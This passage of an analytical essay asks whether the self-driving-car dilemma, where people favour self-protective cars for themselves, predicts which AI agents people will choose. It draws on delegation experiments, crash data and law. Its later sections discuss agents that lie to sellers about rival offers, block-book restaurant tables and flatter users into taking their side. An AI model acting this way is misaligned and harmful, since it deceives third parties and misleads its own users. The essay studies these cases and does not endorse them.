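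A selfish agent may also be bad for its owner. People generally cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with language-model agents as much as with humans when the agents behaved fairly, but not when they behaved selfishly or altruistically. A company whose agent deals with the same suppliers every month therefore has a commercial reason to make it fair. This reason is weaker for someone selling a used car to a stranger, who will probably never deal with that agent again.

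### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments that asked people either to act themselves or to have a machine act for them.

| Experiment | What people decided through a machine | Who pays for selfishness | Effect compared with acting themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Melo and colleagues, 2019 | Whether to run the air conditioning | The other players | More cooperation |
| De Melo and colleagues, 2018 | What to offer and what to refuse | The other player | Higher offers, more refusals |
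| Terrucha and colleagues | How much to contribute | The whole group | More frequent contributions |
| Gill | Whether an AV should hit a pedestrian | One pedestrian | More willingness to harm |
| Köbis and colleagues | How to report die rolls | The researchers | Less honesty |

De Melo and colleagues favour deciding in advance as the explanation for the cooperation they found, but deciding in advance doesn't always make people less selfish. The participants who wrote rules for the die also decided in advance, and about 25% of them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported in person. Perhaps this is because people reporting in person have to tell a new lie with every roll, while rule-writers make one decision for all ten.

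Planning ahead may also help people resist temptations that come from passing discomfort or anger more than it helps them resist a lower price or a higher salary. Air conditioning is most tempting when the car is hot, so deciding beforehand weakens its appeal, but money is about as attractive the day before as it is at the time.

The best-supported explanation for the conflict is how explicit the instruction has to be, because Köbis and colleagues varied this within a single experiment. In the air-conditioning and contribution games, people had to state exactly what the machine would do and could not ask for "comfort" or "profit" and leave the details to the program. A good test would be to give players in the air-conditioning game a dial that runs from the environment to comfort. If cooperation fell sharply, vague instructions would explain much of the conflict.

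It is harder to tell how much the victim matters. In the cooperation experiments, selfishness hurt identifiable players in the same game, while nobody in particular lost when someone misreported a die roll. Gill found that people were less ready to excuse harm to a child, or to five people, which also suggests that they respond to who gets hurt. But participants in the tax game strongly supported the Red Cross, and some still asked their agents to cheat it. The games also differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the victim.

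These distinctions help to predict how people would instruct a car. An owner might well hesitate to enter "kill up to ten pedestrians to save me", because the instruction is explicit and its victims are obvious. Moving a slider towards "occupant safety" could make the car behave the same way while the owner thought only about safety.

### Instructing a delegate and choosing one

A car buyer usually picks a finished product that the manufacturer has already programmed, perhaps without knowing what it would do in a crash. The buyer can thus avoid giving the explicit instruction that seems to restrain people, and can blame the manufacturer for the result.

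In some experiments, people choose a delegate. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people how human and machine agents had reported past die rolls, and let them pick one. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine. In the collective-risk dilemma, however, people choosing among five programs were less likely to pick the one that never contributes than a model based on earlier human play had predicted.

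In both cases, people may have chosen the delegate they expected to earn them the most, although the two results look opposed. A dishonest agent raises its principal's payment at no risk, whereas a program that never contributes makes its principal more likely to lose everything. If self-interest explains both choices, which AI agents people choose will depend heavily on whether selfish agents benefit their users.

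Experiments with human delegates suggest that blame matters too. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe one by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could either decide how much money to give someone else or choose an agent to decide for them. They tended to choose the agents who gave least, and recipients ended up with less than when people decided for themselves. In another, by Bartling and Fischbacher, recipients could punish unfairness. Outcomes were about as fair with delegation as without it, partly because agents chose more fairly when they could be punished. An AI agent does not fear punishment, so its owner or developer would have to bear the consequences for punishment to have the same effect.

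Many people would rather not use a delegate. After trying both, 74% of participants in the language-model experiments said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, as did most participants in the 2022 collective-risk experiments. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, this preference was strongest among honest participants, so the people who keep using such agents may be less honest than average. However, reporting ten die rolls takes little effort, and people might feel differently about an agent that saves them a week of phone calls.

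These experiments also leave out most of what happens in a market. No companies competed for the participants' business, and participants did not have to weigh an agent's honesty against its price or convenience. Participants who picked dishonest agents could see exactly how each one had behaved before. Buyers of a car or an AI agent seldom have such a record and must rely largely on what the seller chooses to tell them.

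## What car buyers, makers and lawmakers have done

Step 4 of the five-step inference is a forecast that sellers will supply what buyers choose, so self-protective cars will prevail. Comparing sales of the two cars would test this, but buyers don't seem to have had that choice. No carmaker appears to have sold an AV whose owner can set what it does in an unavoidable crash, or to have advertised a car that protects its passenger whatever the harm to others. Carmakers constantly advertise safety, but they focus on airbags, automatic braking and crash-test ratings.

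The nearest thing on sale to a self-protective car is probably one with a choice of driving styles. In October 2025 Tesla released a "Mad Max" profile for its driver-assistance system, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the other profiles. A human still has to watch the road, so the car is not an AV in the sense used here. The profile suggests that a company will sell owners a setting that favours them over other road users. But the owner gains time and shares the extra danger, so sales of such a setting wouldn't measure demand for self-protection.

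Nobody has advertised passenger priority, which is a little surprising because in the Chinese robotaxi experiment, people who read that companies put passengers first were much more willing to ride. A company that believed this result would have a reason to make the promise, unless the promise also had a drawback.

### The Mercedes-Benz remark

In October 2016, four months after the *Science* article, Mercedes-Benz seemed to say that its self-driving cars would protect their occupants first. Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety there, told the magazine Car and Driver at the Paris motor show that a car should "save the one in the car". New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) repeated the magazine's interpretation that all the company's future self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that they would do so even if it meant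 sacrificing pedestrians.

Mercedes soon withdrew the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reprints a statement from Daimler, the parent company, denying that it had ever decided in favour of occupants. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. It also told Jalopnik that von Hugo had been misquoted and that some of his words were missing. carsales' *Save the driver, says Benz* carries the same quotation, but that doesn't show whether the quotation is complete, particularly if both outlets drew on one interview.

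Even as printed, von Hugo's reasoning supports the self-protective car less than the headlines suggested. He said that if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, you should prevent that one. By this reasoning, protecting the passengers may be the safer bet, because a car has much more information about them than about what will happen to people outside after it swerves. But in the passenger-sacrifice scenario, swerving is certain to save ten people, so the same argument would favour swerving.

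Jalopnik thought Mercedes had no good answer, because a luxury brand that promised to save its cars' occupants would sound monstrous, and one that promised to save pedestrians would be telling customers that their car might kill them. Von Hugo also said that 99% of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations, and Daimler said roughly the same.

The episode is a single case, but it is some evidence against the claim in step 4 that sellers answer only to buyers. Mercedes also had to consider the press, the courts and people who would never own one of its cars. The retraction is much weaker evidence about the software, because a company can stop talking about passenger priority and still build cars that favour passengers, perhaps without anyone there deciding to.

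### What the patents describe

Google's patents show in more detail how engineers might handle risk to other people. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent that Google applied for in 2012, describes an AV stuck behind a truck that hides a traffic light. Moving into the next lane would give the AV a better view but might cause an accident. The software gives each possible bad event a number for its severity, multiplies that number by the event's probability, and adds up the results. The table shows the accidents in this example.

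| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the AV from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The AV hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

These penalties add up to 6.5, or 8 with another 1.5 for information that the sensors would lose by moving. The move would raise the chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%, which Teller and Lombrozo score as a gain of 30. The net score is 22, above their threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If it had planned to turn right at the light, the move would add a penalty of 50 and the car would stay in its lane.

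In Google's patent, hitting a pedestrian counts for five times as much as the worst collision with another vehicle. A car forced to choose between the two using these numbers would take the head-on collision and spare the pedestrian, so it would not be self-protective. This isn't evidence that Google valued pedestrians more than passengers. Occupants have a steel shell and airbags, so the lower number may only mean that they are more likely to survive. The numbers are also just examples in a patent about detecting traffic lights.

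Krügel and Uhl point out that these patents don't specify who sets the severity numbers or how. That seems the most important point for step 4, because whoever chooses 100,000 over 20,000 has largely decided how the car trades its passengers' safety against other people's, and a buyer would never see the figure. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google's project, later obtained a patent with the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), so it kept an interest in the method, though a patent doesn't show that any car uses it.

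Another Waymo patent could help pedestrians without any sacrifice by passengers. Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Patents Tech to Curtail Pedestrian Injuries* (2017) describes a car body that becomes less rigid when the computer predicts that the car will hit someone. The surveys could not include such a design, because somebody had to die in every crash they described.

### Taxis that nobody in them owns

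Most people who ride in AVs today are taxi passengers. By September 2026, Waymo's driverless service covered 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed about 1.53 million rides that month, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

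Waymo chooses the software that drives these riders. A rider who cared about the crash rule could in principle switch to a competitor, but no company seems to publish its rule, so riders can't compare them. The service has grown without any promise to put passengers first, which fits the suggestion from Study 6 of the American surveys that people are fairly content with a car whose crash rule nobody mentions. This growth is weak evidence of what an informed buyer would do, since a ride averages about four miles and requires no commitment.

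A taxi operator that chooses its cars' software has different incentives from the buyers in the surveys, because it can expect to pay for injuries its cars cause, whether the victim is a passenger or a pedestrian. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent than for the general population of drivers.

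The operator also needs permission to keep driving, and the risk of losing it is a reason to avoid harming pedestrians. Waymo must apply to the California Public Utilities Commission, as it did in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), and the commission approved the company's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because officials believed that the company had held back information about the crash, and General Motors gave up on the service the following year.

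The survey scenario also fits taxis badly because they often have no passenger to protect. Hubbard calculates from the regulator's data that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard.

### Who has been getting hurt

If taxi software were protecting riders at other people's expense, pedestrians and cyclists should have benefited less from it than riders. The best available figures come from Waymo, which compares its crashes over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, with those it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The rates below are per 100 million miles, and the first three are converted from Waymo's totals.

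| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 37 | 3 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 25 | 4 | 84% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 17 | 3 | 84% |
| Airbag goes off in the vehicle itself | 111 | 6 | 95% |

The last row uses airbag deployments as a measure of danger to riders, because Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved and doesn't report riders separately. The company says it didn't want to focus on the people in its own cars. Airbag deployments are a rough measure because they can happen without injuries, and riders can also be hurt in crashes where no airbag deploys.

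Pedestrians appear to have gained about as much as riders, and cyclists and motorcyclists slightly less. The gap between 84% and 95% isn't good evidence of favouritism, because the 84% figure is based on nine cyclist crashes and six motorcyclist crashes. The software could still be biased towards passengers, as in the earlier example of versions A and B. A regulator would need to compare two versions of Waymo's software to detect this, but the public figures only show how one version compares with human drivers.

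The comparison also depends on the benchmark. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and Waymo adjusts for this in its injury figures but not in its airbag figures. Its cars also drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Still, an independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's advantage was smaller in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

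Waymo's next update, in September 2026, extended the record to 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) notes that the reductions were again larger for pedestrians and cyclists than for crashes overall.

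### Rules in Germany, the EU and Britain

Most governments have avoided the question of whom a car should save. The main exception is Germany, where the transport ministry set up an ethics commission that published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. As Mayer and colleagues summarise them, the rules neither require nor forbid a car to sacrifice a few people to protect many, but a car must not sacrifice people who create no traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who do, such as its passengers.

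The German rule matches neither of the cars in the surveys. A car that swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian to save its one passenger breaks the rule, and so does the utilitarian car when it kills a pedestrian to save five passengers. The original barrier scenario is harder to classify, because a car that stays in its lane kills ten people, but some would say, using Foot's distinction, that it has only failed to aid them. On the most natural reading, though, a program that always puts its passenger first is incompatible with the rule.

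Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is binding, unlike the commission's advice, but it covers less. It requires cars to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above property and animals. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Being a passenger is presumably not a personal characteristic, so the law leaves open whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians. German legislators had reason to be careful, because in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use the people on board as a means of saving others.

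The European Union went further in 2022. An annex to the European Commission's regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) repeats the ban on weighing personal characteristics and adds that a vehicle may not rank the lives of people outside it below the lives of those inside. A self-protective car ranks them that way, so a manufacturer could not lawfully get one approved under this regulation. An earlier expert report for the Commission had already moved in this direction. Krügel and Uhl cite its recommendations that AVs should adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users and that developers should recognise that how driving distributes risk is partly an ethical matter.

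The rule may be hard to enforce. An official can check that the code contains no explicit instruction to protect the passenger first, but a slight preference for the passenger could also come from how close the car drives to the kerb, or from the severity numbers an engineer entered. The EU rule is probably more effective at excluding the self-protective car in the surveys than the milder favouritism a real manufacturer might build.

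Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles under which AVs will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes an authorised company answerable for how each car drives. The Act has no rule on how a car should weigh its passengers against anyone else, but like the taxi operators' liability, it moves that decision from the owner to the company.

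Bonnefon and colleagues worried that a rule requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people would deter buyers and delay safer cars. Driverless taxis reached the public later in Europe than in the United States and China, but this is probably not evidence of that effect, because the leading companies are American and Chinese and the EU regulation as adopted in 2022 allowed only small production runs of each model. Nobody appears to have measured whether the crash rules themselves deterred anybody.

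Buyers have had little opportunity to react to the rules. A rule can deter them in the way the surveys suggested only if cars are on sale and buyers know about the rule. Private buyers have had few, if any, fully driverless cars to refuse, and probably few people have read the annex. Study 6 also asked about rules that order a car to minimise deaths, and none of these rules does that. The prediction that regulation deters adoption therefore remains untested for AVs. It could be tested if a company sold AVs to private owners in Europe and its competitors or the newspapers told those owners about the rule.

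### Heavy vehicles

Buyers of ordinary cars have made a related choice for decades. In a collision, a heavier vehicle tends to protect its occupants and endanger those in the other vehicle. In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) estimated from American crash records that, with the weight of one's own car held constant, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%. They put the total cost to other people at up to $136 billion a year.

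In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, White (2004) estimated that for every million light trucks (including SUVs and pickups) that replace cars, 34 to 93 more people outside the trucks die each year. She also estimated that for each fatal crash the trucks' occupants avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happen to others. This is much closer to a real social dilemma than anything the AV surveys measured, because White estimated the risks themselves instead of relying on people's opinions of them.

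Heavy vehicles also affect safety more than crash rules do. In the earlier worked example, a million owners who switched to self-protective cars would cause about one extra death a year among other people, compared with White's 34 to 93 for trucks. Her ratio of 4.3 implies that the trucks save at most about 8 to 22 of their own occupants, if we treat the number of fatal crashes as roughly equal to the number of deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, that protection is worth up to $80 to $220 a year to each owner, compared with one dollar for the self-protective crash rule. Somebody who pays for a heavy car because it is safer might still ignore the crash rule, because it protects them far less.

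Light trucks, which are dangerous to people outside them, now make up roughly four fifths of new vehicles sold in the United States, but it is harder to tell how many people bought one to protect themselves. In *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, the economist Shanjun Li (2012) tried to estimate this using a model of how buyers trade safety against price and other features. He attributed about 12% of the light trucks sold in 2006 to an arms race among buyers seeking to protect themselves. If that is roughly right, self-protection accounts for many sales, but most of the demand has other causes.

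Light trucks may be popular for many reasons other than self-protection. They have room for children and dogs, they can tow a boat, and many people like their looks and the view from a high seat. Manufacturers earn more on them, and American fuel-economy rules have long been less strict for light trucks than for cars. A parent who buys an SUV for the third row of seats hasn't decided that strangers' lives matter less, even though the effect on strangers is the same as if they had.

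Many buyers probably don't know how dangerous a vehicle is to people outside it. For decades the US government's star ratings covered only the people inside the vehicle, so a shopper could compare two SUVs' ratings without learning anything about the danger to a cyclist. Tyndall (2024), in *The effect of front-end vehicle height on pedestrian death risk*, estimated that a front end 10 centimetres higher raises the risk of death for a pedestrian it hits by 22%, a figure few buyers could guess by looking at the vehicle.

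The safety ratings buyers see also affect what manufacturers build. Until 2009 the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP awarded separate stars for protecting occupants and pedestrians, and cars with excellent scores for the first often did poorly on the second. Euro NCAP then combined the two into one overall rating, so a manufacturer that wanted five stars had to do reasonably well on both. Buyers who used the rating to find the safest car for their families now also rewarded manufacturers for protecting pedestrians.

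Heavy vehicles partly support step 4, because they show that a market can fill with machines that shift risk onto other people and that sellers won't stop this on their own. But they weaken the connection to step 3, because most of this can happen without buyers preferring self-protection. The harm comes with features they want for other reasons. The purchases don't show what the same buyers would choose if one of two otherwise identical cars were labelled as likely to kill more strangers.

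### Bull bars

A bull bar looks like a purer case of self-protection, since it adds no seats or luggage space. It hits pedestrians with a rigid steel frame instead of a bonnet designed to give way. In rural Australia, a bar may well be worth having because it can keep a car driveable after hitting a kangaroo far from help, but in a city it mostly protects the paintwork.

It is less clear that a bar protects the people inside. A stiff frame can interfere with how the front of the car absorbs a crash, and may affect when the airbags go off. City drivers who fit one could increase the danger to pedestrians while gaining little or no safety themselves. Their choice looks more like fashion and ignorance than the calculating self-interest in the surveys, though nobody seems to have measured how many owners believed the bar would save them.

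Since the mid-2000s, the EU has required bull bars to pass pedestrian-impact tests, which rigid steel bars generally fail. This is a small example of the kind of law the American respondents resisted, one that takes away a feature of the owner's car for the benefit of people outside it. It didn't visibly discourage people from buying the vehicles that used to carry the bars. SUVs were a small part of the European market when the EU adopted the requirement in 2005, and by 2023 they made up about half of new cars.

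## What carries over to people choosing AI agents

Step 5 of the inference is that people choosing AI agents face the same conflict as car buyers and will resolve it the same way. Hardly anyone seems to have argued this in print, even in research on cooperation between AI agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses self-driving cars as its first example, but the problems it describes come from ordinary traffic. In one, a car needs to cross several busy lanes, and both it and another car would benefit if it could reliably commit to keep moving, because the other would then make room. Neither that paper nor *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites the car surveys, although Iyad Rahwan, who helped run them, advised on parts of the second paper.

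Hammond and colleagues raise a closely related concern that AI could remove the technical, legal and social barriers that stop people from acting on many selfish incentives. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that, for an assistant that serves only its user, defection (the selfish choice in a social dilemma) "may appear to be the rational course of action". It also counts an assistant as misaligned if it favours its user at society's expense.

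Both arguments are about what would happen if assistants served only their users. Whether users would choose such assistants is a separate question, and step 5 is an attempt to answer it using the car surveys.

Some technical papers use the car dilemma, but for other purposes. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of research on cars that drive cooperatively, calls it useful "as motivation for welfare conflict and public acceptance" before turning to the engineering of merges and intersections. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) cites autonomous driving and carbon trading as examples of social dilemmas to motivate a method for training groups of learning agents. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts the car questions to language models. The model without extra training gave staying on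 course as the car's expected action in 11% of cases when the model was the passenger and in 49% when other people were. This result can be compared with the human surveys, but it doesn't show which models people would choose.

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, who ran the car surveys, have not drawn the inference either. Their 2024 review, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses cars as machines that make moral decisions and treats machines that act on a person's behalf separately, as "moral proxies". It gives several reasons why delegating to a machine might encourage bad behaviour. The user is further from the victim, is harder to catch and can blame the program. None of these reasons depends on a gap between the machine people approve of and the one they buy. The review also mentions that people might give to charity more often if they committed an agent to doing it for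 them.

### The ethical opt-out problem

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan generalised a different lesson from their car surveys. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* (2020), they argue that people who dislike a machine's moral rules can refuse to use it. Such people can opt out of self-driving cars by not buying them, and out of algorithms that advise on prison sentences by electing judges who promise not to use them.

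Organ donation is another of their examples. When a patient has a willing donor whose kidney doesn't match, an algorithm can look for another such pair to swap with, ranking possible swaps by points. Before 2016, one American programme gave patients aged 6 to 17 four times as many points for their age as for being at the same centre as the donor, while another gave slightly more points for being at the same centre than for age. People who think the priorities are unfair may decide not to donate. Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether designers should give in to these people or try to persuade them, since designers would need to know what people object to either way.

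Someone who rejects a utilitarian car can keep driving an ordinary one or buy a self-protective AV. The opt-out problem is mostly about people keeping the ordinary car and forgoing the safety that AVs offer. Step 5 is about people buying the self-protective AV, so it depends on a rival product that serves its owner better. Both alternatives are easy with AI agents, because users can do the task themselves or switch to another company's app in a few minutes. The developer of a considerate agent could therefore lose customers faster than a carmaker would, provided that customers notice what the agent does for other people and object to it.

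Bonnefon and colleagues also tested whether merely mentioning moral conflict puts people off AVs. Some Americans read three crash dilemmas before answering questions about AVs, and others answered the questions first. Among the 264 who had never heard of the dilemmas, the order made no detectable difference to how safe they thought AVs were or how likely they were to buy one. Both groups' average likelihood of buying was about 3 on a seven-point scale. This should somewhat reassure a developer who wants to be open about how an agent treats other people. But respondents didn't learn which rule the cars would follow, so the experiment can't show whether they would reject a car over a rule they disliked.

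The people an AI agent deals with can opt out too. A supplier can refuse to negotiate with an agent that lies, and a restaurant can stop taking bookings from an assistant that cancels most of them, whereas a pedestrian can't refuse to share the street with self-protective cars. The owner of a selfish agent may therefore lose deals and bookings, a risk that the owner of a selfish car doesn't face.

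### Seven differences

The table compares a car's crash rule with an AI agent's disposition, meaning how much the agent puts its principal's interests ahead of other people's.

| Feature | Car | AI agent | Effect on self-serving choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | The owner's life | Usually money or time | Less likely in any single case, because giving up $5 takes no heroism |
| How often the conflict arises | Almost never | Perhaps every day | More likely, because small gains add up to a sum the owner notices |
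| Visibility of the victim | A person in front of the car | Often a stranger, or many people who each lose a little | More likely, because nothing reminds the owner of the harm |
| Repeated dealings and reputation | None, since pedestrians can't avoid the car | Common between firms, rare in one-off sales | Less likely where others can recognise a selfish agent and refuse to deal with it |
| Liability | Increasingly the manufacturer or operator | Unsettled | More likely while victims bear the loss |
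| Inspecting or changing the disposition | Owners can do neither | Users can give new instructions but seldom see how the agent carries them out | More likely, because a user can ask for results and ignore the methods |
| Who chooses | A private buyer or a taxi operator | A person, a firm or a state | More likely for firms under strong competition, less likely for those that depend on goodwill |

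The first two rows support opposite conclusions. In the earlier worked example, a self-protective crash rule was worth about a dollar a year to the car's owner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes 300 purchases and bookings a year and could save its owner $4 on 50 of them by misleading the seller. The selfish agent would be worth $200 a year, so a purely self-interested person would have about 200 times as much reason to want it as the selfish car.

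The emotional reason is much weaker for AI agents, because few people are horrified by the thought of paying $4 more for a train ticket. The car surveys probably measured mainly the emotional reason, since respondents had just read scenarios in which they died and the actual risk was tiny. Car buyers and AI users could therefore end up with selfish machines for different reasons, and a strong preference in one case would be a poor guide to preferences in the other.

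The restaurant example shows that AI agents can create a real social dilemma. Suppose 1,000 groups want to eat out on a Saturday in a town with 2,000 tables. If each group's assistant reserves one table, every group gets one. If each reserves five, the first 400 groups take every table and the other 600 have to wait for cancellations. This meets Dawes's two conditions without any assumptions about who walks and who drives. Whatever the others do, a group that reserves five can decide later where to eat, but all the groups would be better off if none did this, provided they care more about having a table than about deciding late.

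But the restaurants can also end the dilemma by taking a deposit that customers lose if they cancel late. Where others can penalize inconsiderate agents like this, a selfish owner may prefer a considerate one. Suppose an honest agent earns its owner an amount *v* from each deal and a deceptive one earns *v* + *g*, but a share *q* of potential partners refuse to deal with the deceptive agent. The deceptive agent earns more on average only if (1 − *q*)(*v* + *g*) > *v*, or *q* < *g*/(*v* + *g*). If an honest deal is worth $20 and deception adds $5, the deceptive agent earns less on average once more than a fifth of partners refuse it. The calculation assumes that partners can tell the two agents apart, which may be hard if a new account takes only a minute to set up.

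People may also lose more by being considerate to strangers when a machine acts for them. In a trust game that Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff describe in their 2024 review, a first player decides whether to trust a second, who can then repay the trust or keep the gain. People repaid 75% of human partners but only 34% of machines. The owner of a trusting agent would therefore lose out more often than a trusting person would, which is a reason to want a warier agent. An agent can be wary without exploiting anyone, but its owner might not be careful to distinguish the two.

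Liability could change the incentives in several rows at once. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that the law was underdeveloped on AI agents' contracts and on who is liable for the harm agents cause. If courts make users pay for their agents' broken bookings, users will want careful agents. If developers have to pay, they will probably restrict every user's agent, as a taxi operator sets one crash rule for its whole fleet.

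### Choosing by results

Users will mostly judge an agent by its results. Suppose one shopping agent gets lower prices than another because it tells sellers about rival offers that don't exist. A user who compares the prices will pick it without knowing that it lies or wanting an agent that does. Hammond and colleagues count consumers' choices among the selection pressures on AI, the forces that determine which systems spread. Self-serving agents could spread this way even if step 3 were false and no user preferred them for being self-serving. SUVs seem to have become common in much the same way.

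How much a preference for self-protective agents can affect people's choices depends on whether equally capable agents differ in how they treat others. An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, suggests that they can. Groups of language-model agents played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Agents running on Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while those running on GPT-4 began at about 70% and declined. Newer models have since replaced both, but the two were similar in ability at the time. Someone who chose between them on ability or price would have ended up with a more or less cooperative agent by accident.

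The car surveys also questioned only private individuals. A purchasing manager who picks a tough negotiating agent is doing the job the company pays for and may feel no conflict about it. The gap between what people approve of and what they would buy therefore helps little in predicting what firms will do, and even less in predicting what a government will do when it chooses a system to advise its negotiators or its army. Evidence about firms would have to come from what they buy and how they use it.

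Developers will often make the choice before any user does. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to run most agents. If a developer's model acts for both the buyer and the seller, the developer can't make it cheat the other side without cheating one of its own customers. A developer that supplied every agent would be choosing between making them all selfish and making them all considerate, and in a social dilemma everyone is better off if they are all considerate. This is close to Gogoll and Müller's single ethics setting for all cars, except that a company would choose the setting instead of the government. Competition weakens the argument, since a rival can offer an agent that takes advantage of everybody else's. Developers may also side with their users. According to the 2024 review, experts in the AV industry were keener to save passengers than the general public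 was, perhaps because they felt a duty to their customers.

### What users of AI assistants choose

The best recent evidence on actual choices concerns flattery. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, and the reported statistics imply that the rest split fairly evenly between the other two. Neither the order of the conversations nor their topic made a detectable difference.

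People who chose the flattering assistant tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They therefore preferred it for the pleasant conversation. It would be a stretch to say that it serves its user's interests the way a self-protective car does, because telling people they are right may harm them.

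In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) similarly found that their 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and rated those assistants as more competent and trustworthy. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had little or no effect, except that introverts trusted introverted assistants less.

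*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer to a case where the user is in conflict with somebody else. Participants discussed a personal conflict with an AI over eight exchanges. The researchers had told the flattering version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and to assume that the user was not in the wrong. People who talked to it trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. The other person was therefore worse off because the assistant took its user's side, and the user liked the assistant better. But participants hadn't asked the AI to take their side, and they may not have realised that it was doing so.

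These results suggest that a considerate agent that refuses a request or raises an objection will feel like the challenging assistant, which most people did not choose. An agent that quietly books one table instead of five might avoid this problem, because its user would have no refusal to resent. Some people do want to be challenged, though. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely than those who chose the flatterer to say that their assistant gave the most objective advice.

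*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey of attitudes to robots, is a useful check on how to interpret differences between what people want for others and for themselves. Respondents rated whether they would seek out various services and whether they would be glad the services existed for others who wanted them. On what appears to be a 0-to-1 scale, a home robot that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls averaged 0.67 for oneself and 0.83 for others. A robot that suggests breaks to someone overwhelmed with work averaged 0.49 for oneself and 0.72 for others.

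Neither robot benefits its owner at a stranger's expense, so a gap of this kind can appear without any social dilemma. People give up nothing by being glad that others can have something they don't want themselves. This may also explain some of the drop in the car surveys between wanting utilitarian cars for others and wanting to buy one.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which users choose between an AI assistant that puts them first and one that also protects the other people affected, or a study of whether people would keep using an assistant that refuses to harm third parties for them. The closest is the supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, in which people picked dishonest agents to report die rolls, but those agents had one trivial task and their dishonesty cost only the researchers money. Researchers could easily have participants use two shopping agents, one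 of which never misleads sellers, for a few weeks with their own money and then decide which to keep. Telling only half of the participants how the cheaper deals came about could also show whether people prefer selfish agents or just low prices.

### The case for step 5

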